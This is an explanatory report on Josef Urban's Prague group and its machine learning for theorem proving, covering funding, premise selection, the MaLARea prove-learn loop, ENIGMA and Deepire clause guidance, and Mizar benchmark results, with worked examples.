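# Josef Urban's automated reasoning group in Prague and machine learning for theorem proving

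## The group, its funding and what a machine-checked proof is

The automated reasoning group that Josef Urban built at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), part of the Czech Technical University in Prague, trains machine learning systems to help computers prove theorems. The systems learn from large libraries of formal mathematics, which is written in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. Urban ran his first experiments of this kind in 2003 on the Mizar library. Most of the later work has been on premise selection (choosing which known facts a prover should use), the ENIGMA systems (guiding a prover's search) and autoformalization (translating ordinary mathematical text into formal text).

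Formal proof is about the clearest example of AI output that people can verify. A learned model can propose facts, proof steps or whole proofs by any method, and can be wrong most of the time, because a separate and much simpler program checks each proposal and rejects it if any step fails. People therefore don't have to trust the model, though they do have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant.

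### Proof assistants, automated provers and the Mizar library

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Mizar, Isabelle, Lean and Megalodon are examples. Published proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and excellent mathematicians make serious mistakes in them. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, a project summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, gives this as the reason for using Isabelle. Engineers use the same tools to check software and hardware. Amazon, Apple and ARM verify safety-critical systems with them, according to CORDIS's *Reinforcement learning to improve proof-automation in theorem proving*.

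A very small theorem can serve as an example. A topology on a set X is a collection T of subsets of X, the "open sets", which includes the empty set and X itself, along with every union of its members and every intersection of finitely many of them. The theorem is that every member of T is a subset of X. A proof assistant needs a proof even of a statement that a student would call obvious. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a formal topology that contains this proof under the name topology_elem_subset. The proof takes 12 lines of Megalodon. Apart from basic set theory, it depends directly on two earlier items, the definition of a topology and a theorem that a topology on X lies inside the power set of X (the set of all subsets of X). Since T lies inside the power set of X, any U in T is a member of that power set, and so U is a subset of X.

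In a proof assistant a person traditionally writes such steps out. An automated theorem prover, such as E or Vampire, searches for them without human help. It receives the statement and some premises, meaning facts already established, and usually looks for a contradiction: it assumes that the statement is false and tries to derive an absurdity. To do this it first turns everything into clauses, statements of the form "A or B or C". The premises of the example become, roughly:

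- T is not a topology on X, or T lies inside the power set of X.
- A does not lie inside B, or z is not in A, or z is in B.
- U is not in the power set of X, or U is a subset of X.

Three more clauses express the assumption that the theorem fails for some particular sets: t is a topology on x, u is in t, and u is not a subset of x. The prover combines clauses in pairs. From the first premise it derives that t is a subset of the power set of x, then that u is in that power set, then that u is a subset of x. This contradicts the last assumption and finishes the proof after a handful of combinations. But the same clauses can also be combined in ways that don't help the proof, and with hundreds of premises the useless combinations far outnumber the useful ones. Most of the group's research is about that problem.

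The Mizar Mathematical Library is the group's main source of training data and test problems. People have written its formal proofs by hand over decades. These proofs make the library valuable for machine learning because each one records which earlier facts its author used. Urban's MPTP (Mizar Problems for Theorem Proving) translates the library's theorems into a format that E, Vampire and similar provers can read. Mizar40, a widely used collection, contains 57,880 problems in this format.

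Researchers give these problems to provers in two settings. In the human-premises setting, called "bushy" in the papers, the prover receives the statement and only the earlier facts used in the human proof. For the topology example, these are the power-set theorem and the definitions behind it. In the hammer setting, called "chainy", the system receives everything that precedes the statement in the library and must find the few useful facts. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, describe the hammer versions as typically much harder, so success rates in the two settings are not interchangeable. Even with human premises, Vampire's default strategy, without learned guidance, solved only 1,543 of 5,000 Mizar problems in their tests, at a limit of roughly 12 seconds per problem.

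The hammer setting is named after hammers, tools that select premises from a proof assistant's library, pass the problem to automated provers and, where possible, turn their answer back into a proof that the proof assistant accepts. Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, includes this last step, but *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) points out that Megalodon's hammer, aby, so far does not. A bug in an outside prover therefore only wastes some of a Sledgehammer user's time, because Isabelle will reject the faulty proof, whereas an aby user must also trust the outside prover and the translation.

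### What a checked proof guarantees

If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid step, a checked proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, with the definitions exactly as written. This guarantee holds whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

A file can pass the checker even if its proofs are incomplete. Proof assistants let authors leave a hole in a proof and fill it later, using the placeholder "sorry" in Isabelle or "admit" in Megalodon. A theorem with a complete proof may also depend on another theorem whose proof has a hole. Urban therefore used a script that reports, for each theorem in the topology part, whether it has a hole itself or inherits one from the theorems it depends on. topology_elem_subset has neither. The script ignores everything outside the topology part, so this result assumes the facts in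 the underlying set theory library. Urban had replaced most of the library's proofs with "admit" to keep the file short, because his colleague Chad Brown had already proved those facts elsewhere.

The checker does not guarantee that a definition captures the intended concept. If whoever wrote the definition of a topology had forgotten the condition about unions, the checker would still accept the proof of topology_elem_subset, since it uses only the fact that T consists of subsets of X. The theorem would still be true, but it would apply to some collections that are not topologies, and the checker's output would not reveal the mistake. A definition with contradictory conditions would be worse, because no T could satisfy it and every statement beginning "if T is a topology on X" would hold vacuously.

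Mistakes of this sort occurred in Urban's experiment, where the language models at first sometimes wrote stubs, or special cases in place of general definitions and theorems. Urban calls this dangerous because a model can later treat the simplified version as final. Finding such errors means comparing the formal text with the original. Bryant and colleagues begin this comparison for three major theorems by printing each in mathematical shorthand next to its Isabelle version. A careful reader also has to check the definitions, since a statement only a few lines long can use half a dozen defined terms, any of which may be wrong. Machine checking removes the need to read the proofs, but somebody still has to read the definitions and statements.

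### Urban, his colleagues and the AI4REASON project

Urban came to the subject by writing formal mathematics. *Scientific CV of Josef Urban, Ph.D* lists a master's degree in mathematics (1998) and a doctorate in computer science (2004), both from Charles University in Prague, and seven formal articles from 2001 and 2002 on large cardinals and order-sorted algebras. He was an assistant professor at Charles University from 2005 to 2009, with a stay at the University of Miami in between, then a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen for six years. He joined CIIRC in September 2015.

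His co-leader there was Martin Suda, who works mainly on Vampire. An undated staff page, CIIRC's *AR*, lists both as principal investigators and Suda as head of the group. Jan Jakubův wrote the first ENIGMA paper with Urban in 2017, and Karel Chvalovský has worked on the neural versions of ENIGMA. Thibault Gauthier developed TacticToe, a system that learns to choose proof steps inside the proof assistant HOL4. Chad Brown wrote Megalodon. Mikoláš Janota specialises in solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. RICAIP's *Mikoláš Janota* describes him as head of CIIRC's Formal Methods group. Cezary Kaliszyk, at the University of Melbourne as of 2025, has published with Urban since 2012 and co-authored a large share of the work.

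Urban arrived at CIIRC as the AI4REASON project began. The European Research Council (ERC) funded the project with a €1.5 million Consolidator Grant, and it ran until October 2020. European regional funds and the Czech education ministry provided a larger sum for a second project, which ran from 2017 to 2023 with two other Czech universities as partners. Its main goal was to build a new research group under Urban. CIIRC's *Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning* puts the project's costs at CZK 127.3 million, about €5 million.

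According to CORDIS, AI4REASON's plan had three stages. The researchers would first develop methods that learn from existing proofs how to guide new ones, then combine these into systems that alternate between proving and learning, and finally draw on informal as well as formal mathematics. By the end of the project, the team expected automated provers to handle at least 50% more theorems from large verification efforts such as Flyspeck and seL4.

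Flyspeck is the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Urban and Kaliszyk are among the resulting paper's 22 authors. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers proved in Isabelle that the code meets its specification. Again, the proof does not establish whether the specification is the right one. Each proof took tens of person-years, according to CORDIS's *Strong Modular proof Assistance*, so even a partial gain in automation looked worth paying for.

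It is unclear whether the team met its target. The report on the last project period, CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Large-Scale Computer-Assisted Reasoning*, claims an overall gain of 40–70% in proving theorems over large theories compared with the state of the art before the project. Better premise selection accounted for an improvement of about 25%. Learned guidance inside the prover had a much larger effect, raising the number of theorems the best open system proved in the same time from 15,000 to 25,000. These gains on the tested problems are large for the field, and the larger ones are well above 50%. But the report mentions Flyspeck and seL4, which were part of the promise, only as motivation and gives no results for either. The original plan also did not specify a time limit or test setting for measuring the gain.

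### New grants, Gothenburg and a new institute

Urban's institutional base has changed since 2025. The names are confusing because two grants are called NextReason and two things are called AI4REASON.

The first NextReason grant comes from the Czech Science Foundation's EXPRO scheme. According to CIIRC's *NextReason*, it runs from January 2025 to December 2029, with Urban as principal investigator and a budget of CZK 49,505,000, all of it for CIIRC. This is close to the scheme's maximum. CIIRC's announcement of the award says that EXPRO supports risky projects by experienced researchers with up to CZK 50 million over five years. The grant's aims include complex proofs, mathematical discovery and the automatic formalization of contemporary mathematics.

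The second is an ERC Advanced Grant from the 2024 call, hosted by an institution in Gothenburg, Sweden. The Swedish Research Council's *13 researchers in Sweden to receive an ERC Advanced Grant 2024* (2025) reports that 281 of 2,524 applicants won grants in that call, with an average grant of about €2.5 million. The project's objectives on CORDIS overlap with the Czech ones and add methods for breaking hard problems into parts, but they don't include a numerical target like AI4REASON's. By June 2026 the project was hiring. The University of Gothenburg's job advertisement, *Researcher in theorem proving and AI* (2026), offered a 360-day post on NextReason, with the university as employer and Urban as the contact for questions about the project.

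In September 2025, Urban co-founded AI4REASON, a nonprofit research institute in Prague named after his old ERC project. The other founders are Kaliszyk; Stephan Schulz, who wrote the prover E; and Robert Veroff, an emeritus professor at the University of New Mexico who has long worked on automated proof. Urban is the director and the other three form the board. Early sponsors include Tomáš Mikolov, known for the word2vec language models, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

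It is unclear what post, if any, Urban now holds at CIIRC. In autumn 2025 the institute's profile still listed him as a Distinguished Researcher at the Czech Technical University. He gives his affiliations as AI4REASON and the University of Gothenburg in both his January 2026 paper and his September 2026 paper with Chvalovský and Suda, though he credits both NextReason grants in the January paper. Two undated CIIRC pages conflict on who heads the AI Department, with the *Automated Reasoning Group* page listing Urban and the *Formal Methods Group* page listing Janota.

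The picture is a little better for his colleagues. Suda and Chvalovský gave the Czech Technical University as their affiliation on the September 2026 paper. Jakubův is listed as a researcher on both undated group pages and Gauthier on one, while Brown is among the alumni. CIIRC was also still recruiting in the field. Its *Open Postdoctoral position in Prague* was for a specialist in automated reasoning, starting in the winter of 2025–26.

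## Learning which facts to use, 2003 to 2016

A library of formal mathematics holds far more facts than any one proof needs. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, counted about 150,000 formulas in the Mizar library and an average of 12 explicit references per human proof. Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, measured how much surplus facts hurt a prover, using the library behind the Kepler proof. They ranked earlier facts by likely usefulness and gave the top ones to Z3, a solver that has no selection method of its own. Given the top 256 facts and 30 seconds per theorem, Z3 proved 12.4% of a sample of theorems. Given the top 740, which included those 256, it proved about half as many.

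### Translating Mizar for provers

Mizar has a rich language with types, whereas E and Vampire take first-order logic, a sparser language of "for all", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". Urban's MPTP translates Mizar into first-order logic. For example, Mizar's version of the Jordan curve theorem reads "for C being Simple_closed_curve holds C is Jordan". MPTP turns this into the statement that, for every A, if A is a simple closed curve and a subset of the plane, then A is Jordan. Mizar also applies many facts about types without stating them, and MPTP has to write these out. As a result, even a problem in the human-premises setting contains 328 formulas on average.

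*Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (Urban and Vyskočil, 2012) describes the first tests. In 2003, provers proved 41% of the exported theorems when given the premises used in the human proofs. This was the first evidence that provers could cope with a library of this size, but the figure was unreliable. For 625 of the 27,449 problems, the prover SPASS showed that the statement did not follow from its premises, so the translation must have lost something. Urban rebuilt MPTP and in 2005 repeated the test on 12,529 theorems from articles that avoid Mizar's built-in arithmetic. E and SPASS together proved 39% in 20 seconds each, with no such failures. *ATP and Presentation Service for Mizar Formalizations* (Urban, Rudnicki and Sutcliffe, 2011) reports nearly the same rate on a larger set, where Vampire alone solved 20,109 of 51,424 problems in 30 seconds each.

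The 2005 experiments also included the hammer setting, in which a learning program chose premises from the earlier library. Using those premises, E and SPASS proved 2,408 of the 12,529 theorems (19%). In 329 of these proofs, they used fewer premises than the human author.

### How the selectors score a fact

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) defines premise selection as predicting which premises from a large set are most likely to lead a given prover, with fixed limits, to a proof of a new statement (the goal). A learner may pick quite different facts from those the human author used, and the choice is good if the prover finds a proof from them.

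Some selectors do not learn. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) describes MePo, an early selector for Isabelle that roughly scores each fact by the share of its symbols that are already relevant to the goal. This method easily misses facts that look unlike the goal but are always used in proofs of similar theorems. Learning methods find these facts by training on old proofs. Each earlier theorem is a training example, with the theorem's features as input and the facts used in its proof as output.

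The features are the symbols in a statement, together with its terms and their parts. Many versions replace all variables with one placeholder, so that "x + 0" and "y + 0" count as the same term. Rare features reveal more than common ones, so each feature f gets a weight:

w(f) = log (number of statements in the library / number of statements containing f)

The k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) then works in three steps, which Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, set out with formulas. It computes the similarity s(b, g) between the goal g and each earlier statement b by adding up the weights of the features they share. (A tunable exponent on the weights is left at 1 here.) It keeps the k most similar statements, the neighbours. Finally it scores every available fact a:

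score(a) = τ × [sum of s(b, g) / |D(b)| over neighbours b whose proofs used a] + s(a, g) if a is a neighbour itself

D(b) is the set of facts used in the proof of b. Dividing by its size splits the credit among those facts, since each one probably mattered less when the proof used many. The constant τ sets how heavily use in past proofs counts relative to resemblance.

Here is an invented illustration. The goal is "the sum of two even integers is even", and the library has 1,000 statements. The symbol "integer" occurs in all of them, "+" in 100 and "even" in 10, so with logarithms to base 10 their weights are 0, 1 and 2. Let k be 2 and τ be 2. Only two earlier theorems contain both "even" and "+", and each has similarity 3:

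- "The sum of two odd integers is even." Its proof used four facts: the definitions of even and odd, the distributive law and a rule for reordering sums. Each receives 3/4.
- "An even integer plus twice any integer is even." Its proof used two facts, the definition of even and the distributive law. Each receives 3/2.

The definition of even and the distributive law therefore both score 2 × (0.75 + 1.5) = 4.5. The two neighbours score 3 each for their own resemblance to the goal, and the remaining two facts score 1.5. The proof needs the top two, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A comparison of symbols alone would have ranked the distributive law low, because the only symbol of any weight it shares with the goal is the common "+".

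Naive Bayes asks instead how probable it is that a fact is useful, given the goal's features. With n(a) for the number of earlier proofs that used a, and n(a, f) for the number of those proofs whose theorem contained f, the basic version is:

score(a) = n(a) × [product of n(a, f) / n(a) over the features f of the goal]

Suppose that 40 proofs in the invented library used the distributive law, and that 4 of the theorems they proved contain "even" and 30 contain "+". The law's score is 40 × 4/40 × 30/40 = 3. If 100 proofs used the associative law of multiplication, but only 2 of their theorems contain "even" and 20 contain "+", that law scores 100 × 2/100 × 20/100 = 0.4, even though more proofs used it. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the fractions as if features occurred independently, which they don't.

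Both methods have trouble with a fact that no proof has used yet. The usual remedy is to add an artificial example for each fact, stating that it is useful for proving itself. They can then at least suggest the fact for goals that resemble it.

These simple methods were appealing because they were fast. A user adds a lemma every few minutes, and the next lemma often depends on it, so the selector has to retrain constantly. More sophisticated kernel methods had done well on small collections, but nobody had yet scaled them to a library of Flyspeck's size, so Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) preferred k-NN in *Stronger Automation for Flyspeck*.

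### MaLARea and the prove-learn loop

A selector can only learn from the proofs it has, so Urban's MaLARea (Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning) trains the selector on existing proofs, uses it to help the provers find new ones, and adds those to the training data. This report calls this a prove-learn loop. Urban described the first version in *MaLARea* in 2007. It begins by running E and SPASS on every problem with all facts available, for up to 64 seconds, and then makes a quick pass using symbol similarity alone. After that it trains naive Bayes on the proofs found so far and attempts the unsolved problems with only the top-ranked facts. Whenever a pass yields a new proof, the system retrains and returns to its lowest settings, 4 facts and 1 second. Otherwise it doubles the number of facts until it reaches 128, after which it quadruples the time.

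Urban tested MaLARea on 252 related problems leading to one half of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, in the hammer setting. Given 300 seconds per problem, E alone solved 89 and SPASS alone solved 81. Together they solved 104 different problems. MaLARea used the same two provers and solved 142 in 21 hours, the equivalent total time. In one run, a late pass with 128 facts and a 4-second limit solved a single problem. Retraining then helped the system solve two more within 1 second each, and then another.

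New proofs help partly because they add examples close to the problems that remain. They are also better examples than human proofs, as the Flyspeck experiments showed. Nearly all Flyspeck theorems formally depend on the definition of "and", which is no use to a prover that has "and" built in. When Kaliszyk and Urban discarded the human proofs and trained only on those found by provers, the share of sampled theorems proved with their best selector rose from 29.4% to 31.9%.

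The loop can also amplify a mistake when it learns from unchecked proofs. In 2007 MaLARea quickly solved a whole set of problems exported from Isabelle, including some that were supposed to be hard. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, traced this to a deliberate simplification in how types were translated, which had made the premises contradictory, so anything could be proved from them. After finding one proof that used the contradiction, Urban and Vyskočil write, MaLARea went on to use it even in problems where an ordinary prover would have missed it. Isabelle would have rejected these proofs.

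In 2013 a rewritten MaLARea won the large-theory division of CASC, the annual competition for automated provers. Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2014) report in *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* that it solved 239 of 750 problems, while the runner-up, a version of E, solved 135. This is strong evidence for combining learned fact selection with tuned prover settings. It is weaker evidence for the original loop, because that year's rules forbade returning to unsolved problems and the new version therefore left out most of the mechanisms for deciding what to try again.

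### Hammers for Flyspeck and Mizar

MaLARea works through a batch of problems over many hours, but someone writing a formal proof wants an answer to one question within seconds. Kaliszyk and Urban built a hammer to meet this need in HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of Flyspeck. They tested it by replaying the library's development from the axioms, with only earlier theorems and proofs available at each step. The system could prove 39% of the 14,185 theorems without human help, running 14 methods in parallel for 30 seconds per theorem on a 14-processor machine.

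A year later Kaliszyk and Urban applied the approach to the whole Mizar library, for its 40th anniversary. They began with 300-second runs of Vampire in the human-premises setting, which proved 48% of the 57,897 theorems. Five further rounds of learning and proving raised the share of theorems with an automatic proof to 55.6%. They then trained their selectors on these proofs and ran the 14 most useful methods in the hammer setting, again for 30 seconds in parallel. Together the methods proved 40.6% of the library. Their best single method in 2013 proved 27.3%, compared with 18% for the best earlier result, which also came from a single method.

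The paper also gives a figure of 56.2%, which counts theorems proved from human premises, learned premises or a mixture, with time limits of up to 300 seconds. The paper introduces this figure as the performance when users choose the premises by hand, but it is better read as the share of the library that provers could prove given some good choice of premises. The gap between 40.6% and 56.2% then suggests how much provers could still gain from better premise selection.

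The 14 methods differ in their selector, the prover and the number of premises passed on. Kaliszyk and Urban ordered them greedily, always adding the method that proves the most theorems still missing:

| Method added | Premises | Prover | Alone | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rankings | 128 | E | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| k-NN on groups of related features | 128 | E | 26.9% | 31.0% |
| Another combination of rankings | 512 | E | 24.0% | 33.4% |
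| k-NN | 96 | Z3 | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 128 | E | 24.2% | 36.4% |
| k-NN | 1,024 | Vampire | 21.2% | 37.2% |
| Eight more methods | 64–1,024 | E or Vampire | 20.0–26.6% | 40.6% |

Together, the methods prove more theorems than any one of them because they fail on different theorems. An attempt with the 64 top-ranked premises fails if an indispensable fact is ranked 65th. A list of 1,024 includes that fact, but the prover may not find a proof among so many premises. No single list length, ranking or prover suits every theorem. Adding a method can't undo a success, since one valid proof is enough and failed attempts use only computing time. Giving one method more time helps less than combining methods. On Flyspeck, a time limit ten times as long raised the best method from 24.1% to 26.8%, while 14 methods together reached 39% in 30 seconds.

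These percentages overstate the labour saved, because the automatically proved theorems tend to be the easy ones. Their human proofs make up only 23.2% of the lines in the proofs of Mizar's named theorems. One exception is a theorem about rearrangements of functions, whose 534-line human proof repeats an earlier argument with the roles of two concepts exchanged. The prover needed only five facts, because it used the symmetry between the concepts to derive the theorem from its earlier counterpart.

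### DeepMath

All these selectors relied on hand-designed features. In 2016 Urban and five Google researchers, including Alexander Alemi, Christian Szegedy and François Chollet, tried neural networks that took the statements themselves as input. They described this as the first large-scale use of deep learning for theorem proving.

Their first network took each statement, in its first-order translation, as a string of up to 2,048 characters. One part of the network turned the goal into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another did the same for a candidate premise. A final part used both embeddings to estimate the probability that the premise would help. The second network read whole words, but 60.3% of the words in the library occur fewer than ten times, so a network has little chance to learn their meaning from use. The researchers therefore represented each defined symbol by the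 embedding that the first network had computed for its definition.

They tested the rankings on about 2,700 theorems, giving E the top 16 premises, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, with about 90 seconds per attempt. E proved 65.1% of the theorems with premises from a strong k-NN selector and 67.9% with premises ranked by the two networks' averaged scores. The networks' advantage was larger for short lists. With only 16 premises, E proved 24.6% using the k-NN selector and 30.5% using the networks. These rates are not comparable with the 40.6% for the whole library, because the test included only theorems that a prover had already proved.

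The methods again complemented each other, and together they covered 80.9% of the test. Two of the networks also led to proofs of 823 theorems that no earlier automatic attempt had proved, out of roughly 25,000. That is probably the more valuable result, since an improvement of under three points over k-NN was modest for the effort. Training a network took up to 20 graphics processors, whereas the selectors of 2013 could train on the entire library in one to three seconds. Blaauwbroek and colleagues, who include Urban, later called the improvement limited for the resources it required. But they saw one clear advantage in giving the network the goal and the premise together, because it can then rate a fact that no proof has ever used, without the artificial examples that k-NN and naive Bayes need.

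## Learning to guide the proof search, 2017 to 2025

Premise selection ends before the prover starts work. From 2017 onwards the group also trained models to steer the prover during the search itself.

### The given-clause algorithm

E and Vampire keep their clauses in two sets, processed and unprocessed. At the start every clause is unprocessed. The prover then repeats three steps:

1. It picks one unprocessed clause, the given clause, and moves it to the processed set.
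2. It combines the given clause with the processed clauses in every way its rules allow.
3. It adds the resulting clauses to the unprocessed set.

The search ends when the prover derives a contradiction, runs out of unprocessed clauses or runs out of time. Ideally, the prover would pick only clauses that end up in the proof, but in practice it relies on rules of thumb, mostly to pick short clauses and old ones first.

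Here is an invented example. The theorem is that if a number is a multiple of 4, the next number is odd. The prover starts with three premises and two clauses that assume the theorem fails for some number c:

- A: x is not a multiple of 4, or x is not prime.
- B: x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
- C: x is not even, or x + 1 is odd.
- D: c is a multiple of 4.
- E: c + 1 is not odd.

Suppose that the prover always picks the clause with the fewest alternatives and, among equals, the oldest.

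| Round | Given clause | New clauses | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | positive |
| 2 | E | none | positive |
| 3 | A | F: c is not prime (from A and D) | negative |
| 4 | F | none | negative |
| 5 | B | G: c is even (from B and D) | positive |
| 6 | G | none | positive |
| 7 | C | H: c + 1 is odd (from C and G); I: c is not even (from C and E); J: x is not a multiple of 4, or x + 1 is odd (from C and B) | positive |
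| 8 | H | contradiction (from H and E) | positive |

Once the proof is known, the selected clauses that it uses are labeled as positive examples and the other selected clauses as negative ones. Clauses I and J are neither, because the prover never selected them. A model that learned to put A last would cut this search from eight rounds to six. In a real search, with thousands of selections, it could save many more rounds.

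### ENIGMA

ENIGMA trains a model on such examples and uses it inside E. It describes each clause to the model by counting small patterns called features. *ENIGMA-NG* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the clause P(f(a,b)), which contains two paths of three symbols when read from the outermost symbol inwards, P–f–a and P–f–b. Other features record a symbol together with its arguments, or count how often each symbol occurs. The model also receives the features of the goal.

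The early versions used a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. This is fast, but the goal's features add the same amount to the score of every clause in a search, so they can change how many clauses the model accepts but not how it ranks them. Decision trees don't have this limitation because they use a series of yes-or-no tests that can involve the clause and the goal together. ENIGMA-NG introduced boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the scores of all the trees are added up.

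E normally keeps several queues of unprocessed clauses, each sorted by a different rule, and takes clauses from them in turn. ENIGMA adds one more queue, sorted by the model, and usually takes about half of the given clauses from it. E's own rules choose the rest, which limits the damage when the model is wrong.

Jakubův and Urban (2019), in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, tested this on all 57,880 Mizar problems with 10 seconds for each. Despite the title they used the human-premises setting, because they wanted to measure guidance separately from premise selection. They started from a strategy (a fixed configuration of E) that was already well tuned, and ran a prove-learn loop:

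| Version | Model picks every clause | Model and E share the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided E | – | 14,933 |
| First model | 16,574 | 20,366 |
| Second model | 21,564 | 22,839 |
| Third model | 22,413 | 23,467 |
| Fourth model | 22,910 | 23,753 |
| Fourth model, deeper trees | 25,100 | 25,397 |

The best version solved 70% more problems than unguided E. More time would not have achieved this, since unguided E solved only 15,554 problems in 30 seconds. Letting E's rules choose some of the clauses helped most at the start. When the first model chose every clause, it missed 2,723 problems that unguided E had solved, but this fell to 782 when E's rules chose half of the clauses.

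Jakubův and Urban did not set aside a test set. The loop added each proof it found to the training data, so the later totals include problems whose proofs the model had already trained on. Still, some version of the system first had to solve each of the 10,647 additional problems without having trained on a proof of it.

### Removing the names

These models identified symbols by name, so they had little useful information when a new article introduced new concepts. In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) removed the names in two ways. For the boosted trees, they replaced each name with the number of arguments the symbol takes. This made addition and multiplication look alike, so they added statistics, such as how often the most common symbol occurs, to help tell clauses apart.

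The other method is a graph neural network. It represents the problem as a graph with nodes for clauses, terms and symbols, and links showing which occurs in which. All nodes of one kind start with the same list of numbers. Over several rounds, the network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so a symbol's numbers come to reflect how it is used in the clauses, regardless of its name. The network scores new clauses in batches, together with hundreds of clauses that E has already processed, because a clause without symbol names means little out of context.

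After three rounds of learning, the trees solved 62.7% more problems than unguided E in 10 seconds, and the graph network solved 55.4% more. The 2019 trees, which used names, had gained 56.5% after three rounds. Those trees were shallower, so the comparison is rough, but hiding the names seems to have done little harm. The two methods also complemented each other, as one version of the graph network solved 2,045 problems that the best trees missed.

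### Setting doubtful clauses aside

However well the prover selects clauses, it still combines each given clause with all the processed ones, so the number of new clauses grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Zarathustra Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues addressed this waste with parental guidance, introduced in *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021). A fast model estimates from the two parents of each new clause whether their combination is worth keeping. In the example above, the pair B and D leads to the useful clause G, while A and D lead only to F. In the training data described in *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022), the parents of clauses in the proof are positive examples, and the parents of all other generated clauses are negative.

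E puts a low-scoring clause into a "freezer" and brings it back only if it runs out of unprocessed clauses. Deleting the clause would use fewer resources, but the model is sometimes wrong. If the only possible proof needed a deleted clause, E could never find that proof. Worse, E could run out of clauses and wrongly conclude that the statement doesn't follow from the premises. Freezing avoids both problems in an unlimited search. Under a time limit, E can still miss a proof because it may not get back to a wrongly frozen clause in time.

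The strongest version of ENIGMA has three phases. The parental model filters clauses first, then boosted trees reject those that look clearly useless, and the slow graph network scores the rest. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) traces these phases in a proof that the closure of the rational numbers between a and b is the closed interval from a to b. E generated about 400,000 clauses. Parental guidance froze 133,869 of them, a logical redundancy test removed 83,871, and the trees rejected 64,364, which left 125,489 for the graph network. The resulting proof has 359 steps, while the human proof takes 80 lines of Mizar. According to Goertzel (2023), parental guidance alone improved ENIGMA by 11.7%, and the three-phase version solved 60% more problems than E's automatic mode, which tries several strategies in turn.

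### Deepire

Suda's guidance system for Vampire, Deepire, scores each clause using only how the prover derived it, ignoring what the clause states. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) introduced the method for problems involving arithmetic and data structures, and *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021) adapted it to Mizar. Deepire's network learns a list of numbers for each axiom and a function for each rule of inference. When Vampire derives a clause, the rule's function computes the new clause's numbers from those of its parents, and a final function turns them into a score. For clause F above, Deepire would use only the fact that it came from axiom A and the negated goal, not that it concerns primes.

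Deepire's network is fast because it needs only one small calculation for each new clause, using numbers it has already computed. In a 504-second search that found a 1,193-step proof about infinite ordinal numbers, the network used only 18 seconds. The trade-off is that Deepire must identify axioms by name. It gives all unfamiliar axioms the same generic code, so it should be less useful than anonymous ENIGMA for a part of mathematics absent from its training data.

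### MizAR 60

Between April 2020 and September 2021, the group combined these systems with better premise selection and ran the prove-learn loop on the whole Mizar library, collecting over three million proofs. To test the hammer setting, it randomly split the theorems into 52,125 for training, 2,896 for development and 2,896 for the final test. It built a portfolio, a fixed schedule of 95 runs that each pair a premise selection method with a prover and a strategy. Each run lasts 2 to 10 seconds, and together they take 420 seconds, the same total as the 14 runs of 30 seconds in the 2013 evaluation.

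To avoid overfitting the portfolio to the development problems, the group repeatedly built schedules on a random half of them, tested them on the other half, and chose one that did well on both. The chosen schedule solved 60.4% of the development problems and 58.4% of the final test problems, compared with 40.6% for the 2013 portfolio. The best single method nearly matched that earlier portfolio, proving about 40% in 30 seconds. Better premise selection also helped. The same version of ENIGMA found 1,089 proofs with premises from a graph network and 870 with premises from k-NN.

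In 2014 Urban offered to bet up to €10,000 that automated systems would prove 60% of the Mizar and Flyspeck theorems by 2024 under the same conditions. Jakubův and colleagues describe the Mizar part as largely completed. That description is fair, though 58.4% is slightly below the target and the new system used faster hardware, including graphics processors.

The paper's other main figure, 75.5%, is the share of problems for which at least one run of any system found a proof during the whole project, with premises chosen by a person or a machine. The comparable figure from 2013 is 56.2%. No single system proves 75.5% of the library. The best single version of ENIGMA proved 56.4% of unseen problems in 30 seconds, using premises chosen by a person.

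Some of the new proofs involve more than routine calculation. ENIGMA took 6 seconds to prove that for every number n there is a larger prime, which required constructing the number n! + 1. The human author's proof of a theorem about prime divisors of Fibonacci numbers uses induction and takes 122 lines. The premise selector found an earlier lemma about common divisors of Fibonacci numbers, from which the theorem follows without induction.

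The most important test for future use was on a newer version of the library, with 242 new articles containing 13,370 theorems. More than half of these theorems use terms that ENIGMA had never encountered. With human premises and 120 seconds per problem, the results were:

| | ENIGMA | E, automatic mode | ENIGMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original library (57,880) | 34,528 (59.7%) | 22,119 (38.2%) | 56.1% |
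| New theorems (13,370) | 5,934 (44.4%) | 3,751 (28.1%) | 58.2% |

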